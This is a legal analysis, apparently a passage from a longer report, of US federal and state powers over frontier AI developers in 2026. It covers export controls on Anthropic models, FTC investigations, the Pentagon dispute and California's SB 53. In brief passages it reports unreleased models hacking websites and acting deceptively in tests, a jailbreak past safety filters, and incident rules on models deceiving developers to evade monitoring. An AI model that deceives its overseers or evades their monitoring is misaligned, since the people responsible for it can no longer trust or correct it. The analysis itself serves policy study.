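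Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, dated June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is when an item ends up with someone other than the approved user. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

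### The legal basis Lutnick cited

Lawyers who commented in the first days had not seen the letter and had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security pointed to a power to require licenses for activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. Reuters and Bloomberg then obtained the letter, and it cited two other provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

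- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security;
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

The weapons power covers services and other support for weapons programs even if no controlled item changes hands, so Commerce would not have had to show that using a model is an export. But it would have had to connect the models to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, though the dispute was about hacking.

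Under the provisions Lutnick chose, the order was lawful only if the models are items, giving people access to them is an export, and at least one of the two provisions allows a worldwide requirement to be imposed by letter.

### Is a hosted model a controlled item?

The government has a good argument that a hosted model is an item under the export control rules. A hosted model is a set of weights and the software that runs them, stored on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. According to Mayer Brown, the letter treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. But it is hard to see how a model could fall outside the definition of an item when its parts fall within it.

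The model also did not have to be on the Commerce Control List, because section 744.22(b) applies to "any item subject to the EAR", including unlisted items, which are classed as EAR99.

It is hard to decide whether a model is technology or software. If it is technology, the government should be able to identify what the model is needed to develop, produce or use, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not. If it is software, the government avoids that question, but the deemed export rule excludes object code, so Commerce would struggle to restrict access by foreign nationals inside the United States.

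Commerce had tried a more conventional approach in January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips, also added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the export control list. Developers would have needed a license to send those weights to many foreign data centers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that the rule did not cover openly published weights. The rule also did not regulate the use of a model over the internet.

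The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Rozenshtein dates the rescission to the start of President Trump's term, about four months too early. Despite the announcement, the legal status of the entry on weights is not entirely clear. Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing the rule, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the entry as unenforced. Reviving the entry would help an official who wanted to keep Kestrel's weights in the country, but it would not affect foreign customers who send Kestrel questions.

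The regulations also exclude published software and information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a plausible basis for Anthropic to claim that the controls did not cover Fable. That claim looks weak for a hosted model, because Anthropic let the public use Fable but never gave anyone a copy.

The exclusion is much more useful to developers of open-weight models. Once a developer posts the weights for anyone to download, the weights are published and outside the regulations. Export controls could therefore stop an open-weight release only if officials acted beforehand, and even then the developer could argue that the exclusion protects a plan to publish.

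### Is answering a question an export?

This premise is the weakest part of the government's case. A Fable customer types a question and gets an answer. The customer never receives or sees the weights or source code, so it is difficult to say that the developer has released either.

BIS's past positions support the critics. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

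Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. They argue that BIS would not need the bill if it already had that power. This is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

The government has two replies. One is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model to imitate it. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what Fable can do, giving access starts to resemble transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from object code to source code, but the regulations do not treat giving someone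 object code in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so it would better justify limits on bulk use than a ban on all use.

The better reply is that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled items. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argued for examining outputs separately from weights, and Rozenshtein applies the idea to Fable. If a model explains how to build a tool on the control list, the explanation may itself be controlled technology, and the developer has plainly sent it to the user.

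Applied to Kestrel, the rules produce different results for different kinds of access:

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| The developer copies Kestrel's weights to a data center in Canada | Yes |
| A French engineer in California works directly with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export of technology |
| A customer in Canada asks for a soup recipe | Probably not, because a recipe is not "technology" under the regulations |
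| A customer in Canada asks for attack code and gets it | Probably, but of the code and not of Kestrel |

The last case shows a gap in the government's argument. Lutnick required a license to export the models, not their answers, and he did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would need to argue that it could not control the dangerous answers without blocking the models, because Anthropic's filters had failed. That argument depends on disputed facts about the jailbreak.

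### Can a letter cover every foreign person?

Section 4817 mentions controls imposed by "informing a person that a license is required", so the government can impose them by letter. But the section allows these controls only for technology that the government has identified through a process set out earlier in the section. Several agencies must take part in that process and consider how controls would affect American development of the technology and whether they would slow its spread abroad. The process must also include public notice and comment.

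There is no public sign that the government did this for frontier models before June 12. Government lawyers could cite a 2018 notice in which BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI and machine learning. But the notice was only a request for ideas about a very broad field, issued years before anyone had built a model like Fable.

Section 744.22(b) requires no such process, so it is the safer basis for a letter. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require licenses for "specific exports" that risk reaching military intelligence bodies in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea (BIS, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*). Lutnick wrote of possible misuse by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according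 to Reuters reporting cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026).

The provision covers both military-intelligence "end uses" and "end users". "End use" is of little help to Commerce because the regulation defines it as work on certain military equipment, such as development or repair. Stealing data from a power company would not obviously qualify. "End user" is easier to apply because Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, is on the list of end users regardless of what it does with the model.

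A rule about a few countries' spies is still an odd basis for cutting off ordinary users in countries such as Norway. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence but no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person. The government can answer that the regulation also covers the risk of diversion. A Russian military intelligence officer could sign up with a false name and a connection through Norway, so a ban limited to Russian addresses would be easy to evade.

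That reply justifies a broad restriction on anonymous accounts, but not the order's coverage of foreign engineers at Anthropic, whose identities and jobs the company knew. Rozenshtein warned that the order could deny model access to some of the people needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted the engineers two weeks later.

The Act's statement of policy also calls for controls "only to the extent necessary" and describes unilateral controls as generally less effective for items widely available from foreign sources. Anthropic draws on this reasoning when it argues that other models could find the same flaws. But the example Rozenshtein reports is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an American model that Commerce could also restrict. Evidence that a Chinese open-weight model could find the same flaws would have helped Anthropic more.

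Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, traces this dispute to a choice between two tests. Commerce could restrict a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do, or because it has a dangerous ability, regardless of what else is available. The first test would cover few models, while the second could cover nearly all frontier models. Hoefer concedes that, under the first test, waiting for proof of a new danger may mean acting too late. Commerce did not publish either kind of standard.

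### Commerce's defense before Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, defended the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He attributed the evaluation to the Commerce Department's AI institute.

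Kessler also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. This account is reasonable for section 744.22, but it weakens the letter's reliance on section 4817, the other provision Lutnick cited, because that section requires agencies to identify a technology together before Commerce controls it.

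Members of both parties were uneasy, for different reasons. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

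Outside critics think the concern about foreign access was a pretext. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted Fable off the market for Americans too and knew that an order about foreigners would achieve this. The official who spoke to Axios described a failed attempt to pause the whole release and a need to keep the model locked down, which supports that reading.

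The government's best defense is a narrower claim than the one in the letter. It could argue that Anthropic's filters had failed, so Fable might give working attack code to anyone who asked, including foreign spies posing as ordinary customers, and that sending such code abroad is an export. It could add that nobody could separate the safe answers from the dangerous ones in an afternoon, so the only precaution available was a short, complete block, which Commerce lifted within three weeks. If the government's account of the jailbreak is right, this argument is fairly persuasive for anonymous users overseas. It is much less persuasive for a Canadian accountant living in Boston, who could receive object code without a deemed export.

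### What a court could review

An agency that misreads its statute would usually lose under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or poorly reasoned agency actions. But Congress exempted nearly everything Commerce does under the 2018 Act from that law, so a company can't use it to challenge BIS for skipping public comment, ignoring evidence or giving a false reason for its decision. Even strong proof that the order was really aimed at Americans would be difficult to use in court.

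A company can still challenge the order in two ways. It can argue that the order violates the Constitution, for example by restricting speech, though it would face the same difficulties as a developer challenging informal pressure. Or it can argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires* ("beyond its powers"). It must then normally show that the agency broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, not just that the company has a better reading of an ambiguous phrase.

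A federal appeals court applied this demanding test to the 2018 Act in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). A textile company argued that Commerce could not restrict exports to foreign firms over human rights abuses, but the court declined to block the restriction.

The test changes which objections to the June order are worth making. The argument that a query is not an export may well be right, but a judge could find "release", a term in BIS's own regulations, open to interpretation. The argument about section 4817 looks more promising, because Congress wrote that the identification process "shall" include notice and comment. The government could then rely on section 744.22 instead, and the company would have to show that a worldwide ban is clearly not a "specific" one.

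The President also cannot use the 2018 Act to restrict exports of "informational materials", such as books and films. This limit comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most economic sanctions, and the U.S. Code applies it to the 2018 Act twice, once generally and once in section 4817. The Harvard Law Review essay overlooks this and contends that export control law has no such limit. A challenger could argue that a model's answers are informational materials. The government would reply that the protection covers works that already exist, whereas Fable writes its answers on request.

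On June 23, one Anthropic customer sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The customer, Legion LegalTech, is an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. It claimed that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the export control and sanctions statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers' firm (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No judge ruled on any of these questions, so Commerce could still send the same letter to another developer.

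A more careful letter could avoid some of the objections. The 2018 Act also lets the government regulate what Americans do for foreign military intelligence agencies, and BIS adopted rules on this in 2021. Those rules can apply even when the item involved is outside the regulations, according to BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. An order on that basis could cover a service without proof that anyone exported a model, but it would have to concern help to those agencies, not to foreigners in general. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put models with defined abilities in a temporary category of the control list, which would at least let every developer know which models are covered.

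### What the power can obtain

Export controls allowed the government to make a developer withdraw a model within hours, a power it did not have under the Defense Production Act or the institute's agreements. If officials learned of a serious flaw in Kestrel a week before launch, BIS could also send the letter then, and the developer would have to keep foreign users out from the first day.

The controls did not require Anthropic to submit its models for testing or hand over test results. The 2018 Act lets Commerce demand information and issue subpoenas, but only as needed to carry out or enforce export controls. This power would cover records of who used a model and how the developer kept out foreign spies. It might cover tests of the safeguards, since their failure was the reason for the order. A demand for all of Kestrel's safety results would be harder to justify, and the Act does not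 clearly require a developer to run new tests.

Commerce must, however, give the congressional committees responsible for export controls information it obtains under the Act, including confidential license applications, if the chair or the ranking minority member asks. Meeks could therefore request documents about the Anthropic case without the majority's support.

Officials have to bargain for access to a model. Anthropic wanted to offer its products again, and it made commitments about security and future releases while the controls were in place. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers bypass the process in Executive Order 14409, and that companies now know this. A developer that knows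 this may agree to a test that no law requires. But the terms depend on what each side can get from the other, and only parts of Anthropic's commitments are public.

The government's bargaining power may also shrink. It was so great in June because Anthropic couldn't tell its American users from the rest. A developer that checked identity documents before opening accounts could cut off foreign nationals and keep selling to citizens and permanent residents. Losing its foreign revenue and perhaps some of its engineers would still hurt it badly, but officials who considered the model dangerous could not use export control law to stop its domestic sales.

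## Investigative and purchasing powers of federal agencies

An export order can take a model off the market, but it gives officials little right to see the developer's safety records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, is better placed to get them. The government can also use its position as a customer, its emergency powers and congressional subpoenas.

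### What the FTC can ask

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file special reports answering written questions about their business and conduct, even if it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC used the section to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies about companion chatbots, asking, among other things, how the companies tested for harm before and after deployment. An official seeking similar facts about frontier models could use those orders as a template.

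The FTC usually sends such orders to fewer than ten companies, because asking ten or more the same questions requires the paperwork review that BIS's surveys go through. Fewer than ten orders are enough to cover the leading American developers. The fine for not answering is only about $700 a day, so the main threat is a court order to comply.

For suspected violations, the FTC has a stronger tool, the civil investigative demand. This kind of subpoena can require documents, written answers, physical objects and sworn testimony. The statute counts data "stored in any medium" as documents, so the FTC could argue that it may demand a copy of Kestrel's weights. No court appears to have ruled on such a demand, and the statute does not clearly require a company to run new tests.

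In a case about AI safety, the suspected violation would normally be an unfair or deceptive practice. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. If Kestrel's developer advertises that the model refuses to write malicious software, the FTC can ask for the tests behind the claim. If the developer has promised nothing, the FTC has to look for injury to consumers, and the danger that a foreign army might use Kestrel is hard to treat as that kind of injury. Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC might use its powers to track AI development but was unlikely to use them for licensing.

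### How a company contests a demand

A company that objects to a civil investigative demand must first meet FTC staff and try to narrow it. It can then petition the commissioners to limit or cancel the demand within 20 days of receiving it or before the response is due, whichever comes first. The FTC publishes these petitions, so filing one may reveal an investigation the company would rather keep private.

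If the commissioners reject the petition and the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and defying the court's order is contempt. Judges usually side with the agency. Under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. The Supreme Court also said in that case that an agency may investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

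A company can gain time by petitioning against an FTC demand, even if it expects to lose. Suppose the FTC serves a demand on Kestrel's developer on September 1, with answers due in October, and the developer plans to launch on October 20. The developer petitions on September 21, which suspends its duty to answer the disputed questions. The FTC's rules give the commissioners 40 days to decide, so their ruling may not come until October 31, after the launch. A court case would take longer.

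### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the investigation became public on September 30, while the companies faced scrutiny over security incidents they had not previously disclosed. In several incidents, unreleased models had hacked websites or acted deceptively during tests.

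On October 14 the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing materials suggests how the FTC might connect the incidents to its statute. If a company advertised careful safety practices while hiding failures, the FTC could call the advertising deceptive. A theory based on injury to customers would be awkward, because the owner of a hacked website may never have been a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI.

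On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was pitching its planned stock market listing to investors that day. It warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organizations. No lawsuit or settlement appears to have followed by December 6.

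FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. The FTC cannot enforce that view directly, because companies do not need its approval to launch a model. But it can ask a judge to stop a company that is "about to violate" the law, so it could try to block a launch that depended on false safety claims. The developer could probably correct the claims and launch anyway.

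Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which in October announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and remedy them. Curi does not mention a statute that authorizes the mandate. Without one, it is legally a request, although developers know that Ferguson, one of the officials making it, also runs the FTC.

### What the government can get as a customer

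An agency that buys AI can refuse to sign a contract until the developer accepts its terms, and the Department of War already tests the AI it buys. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit by Anthropic, describes this testing. Before the department approves a new Claude model for operational use, the department and outside cloud companies test the model's security. They also give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the evaluation.

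This right lets the buyer test a model before deployment and reject it if it fails. But it covers only the Pentagon's own systems, so Anthropic can sell the public a model that the Pentagon has never approved. A contract could go further and require Kestrel's developer to hand over every frontier model 30 days before public release, or to report serious incidents. Bullock and colleagues considered it reasonably likely that the government would use funding conditions for AI oversight.

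Developers will concede more to an agency when its business is worth more to them. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, a modest sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

In 2026, the Pentagon used its buying power mainly to remove a developer's safety restrictions. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

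### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had already relaxed its terms to let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyze foreign intelligence. During the negotiations it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it did not think Claude was safe for either.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government's other partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

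The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

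The designation threatened Anthropic far more than losing its own contract did. The company estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because many of its customers also work for the military. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, and argues that OpenAI had noticed how its competitor was treated.

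### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because Congress assigned cases under one of the statutes to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
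| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, denied it a hearing and misused the statute, which concerns sabotage of sensitive military systems. The statute also gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated business. A senior Pentagon official weakened the government's case by emailing Anthropic, a week after the ultimatum and a day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because the threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

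The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader statute, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without bad motive if it might manipulate a product to stop it from performing a function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute to cover deliberate subversion but not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on how customers use its product.

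The rulings also differ on whether testing is an adequate alternative to exclusion. Lin faulted the Pentagon for not explaining why its own tests would miss a hidden bias in a new model. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because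 it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November.

A designation does not entitle officials to obtain information, test a model or delay a commercial launch. It is useful to them as a threat in negotiations. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, that threat is credible against any developer that sells to the military, because every such developer can change how its next model behaves. A designation would be harder to justify against a developer that had only refused a safety test, since refusing a test does not stop a product from working.

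### Why a priority order is not an inspection

Hegseth's threat to compel service suggested the use of Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require a company to accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them before its other orders. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Like Section 705, Title I expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it, and a willful refusal carries the same maximum penalty.

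The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale" or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were ordinary terms of sale and that an unrestricted Claude was a different product. The government could reasonably have replied to the second point that dropping the restrictions did not require a new model, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Hegseth never carried out the threat, and no court ruled on it.

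A more basic problem with Title I, for an official who wants to know whether Kestrel is safe, is that a priority order only changes who gets a product first. A government that buys access to Kestrel can test what it receives, but the order does not entitle it to the training logs, the developer's own test results or a look at the next model. Requests for those fall under Section 705, the Act's information power. Before Kestrel's launch, the developer can also object to a priority order on the ground that it does not yet supply the item.

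Officials might try to delay Kestrel indirectly by claiming the developer's computers for defense work, but that would require an actual defense need for the computing time. The Act also bars the President from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption. Wanting to keep a dangerous model from the public would not meet those conditions.

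### Emergency powers and protected agreements

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, lets the President block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests and demand sworn reports about them. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. He could use the Act to stop Kestrel's developer from serving a hostile government's companies, but it does not cover purely domestic sales. Courts may also resist broad readings of it. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include tariffs.

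Another emergency law, Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, lets the President close or seize certain electronic devices during a war or other national emergency. Bullock and colleagues noted that these might include computers and servers, but thought the government was unlikely to use the power on AI.

Section 708, a permanent provision of the Defense Production Act, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, but officials cannot force companies to join. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defense against the antitrust claims they could otherwise face for agreeing to share test results or delay their launches. To sponsor an agreement, the government must find a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the agreement's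 purpose. Frontier developers could use an agreement to warn each other about a jailbreak or set common tests before release.

### Subpoenas from Congress

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject within its jurisdiction on which Congress could legislate. AI safety easily qualifies. Unlike the FTC, it does not need to connect its questions to consumers. The committee can also demand records from agencies, such as the unpublished framework for reviewing models, although the President may claim executive privilege.

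This power will matter more in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts hearings and subpoenas on how developers test models before release and monitor them afterward, as well as questions about the independence of the Commerce Department's AI institute. It advises companies to prepare now and to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

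Refusing a valid congressional subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to President Trump. A committee may have to sue instead, which can take years. Complying is also risky for developers, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they disclose in a hearing, including trade secrets, so committees usually negotiate over sensitive material. Committees cannot order a company to run a test or postpone a launch.

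### The powers compared

| Power | What it can demand | What sets it off | Penalty for refusal | Can it act before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC special report | Written answers about a company's business and practices | A decision to study an industry | Daily fine; court order | Yes, for facts |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Documents, answers, objects and testimony | A suspected violation, such as deception | Court order, then contempt | Yes, but a challenge can outlast the launch |
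| Contract terms | Whatever the developer accepts, including tests | A purchase | Lost business or a claim for breach | Yes, if the contract provides for it |
| Priority order under Title I | Delivery of a product or service ahead of other customers | A national defense need | Fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Doubtful for a product not yet on sale |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Nothing; it excludes a supplier | A finding of risk to government systems | None, because it makes no demand | Yes, but only for government work |
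| Emergency economic powers | Reports on foreign transactions, or an end to them | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Fines; up to 20 years in prison | Yes, for foreign dealings |
| Section 708 agreement | Only what companies agree to do | A threat to national defense and official approval | None for declining to join | Yes, with consent |
| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony | A legislative purpose | Prosecution or a civil lawsuit | Yes, for facts |

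## What state laws compel developers to disclose

Three states require frontier developers to disclose safety information, whether or not they are suspected of breaking the law or anyone wants to buy their models. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

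Federal officials cannot enforce these laws, but they may get information through them. All three laws let state officials share incident reports with the federal government. New York's also lets them share developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. A federal agency can ask for these documents, but the states do not have to send them.

### California's SB 53

The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold, but California expressly counts the computing used to modify a model later. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only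 to large frontier developers.

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
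- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gives bad medical advice falls outside this definition, however many people it harms one at a time.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The developer must follow the framework, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

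Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer need only report basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information satisfies the requirement.

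The report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so Kestrel's developer could post it at launch and leave officials no time to react. The developer can give Kestrel to outsiders mainly for evaluation without first publishing a report, which makes voluntary testing easier. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from anything it publishes under the law, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

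A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers often use a new model in their own research for weeks or months before selling it, so officials can learn more from these summaries before a release.

SB 53 does not specify what these summaries must contain, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) points out. The paper recommends that developers report how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can fool its monitors. It suggests giving the most sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. A developer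 could omit all of this from its summary and still argue that it had complied.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

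Only the fourth can apply before any harm has occurred. The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

The law also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

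But the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on Kestrel's speed and discovers a danger may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of law, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law.

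SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or violating its own framework. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so.

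### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version brought the law much closer to California's. It limits penalties to $1 million for a first offense and $3 million for later ones. The original bill allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

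The text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's definitions and requires nearly the same framework, release reports and internal-use summaries. It differs from SB 53 mainly in these ways:

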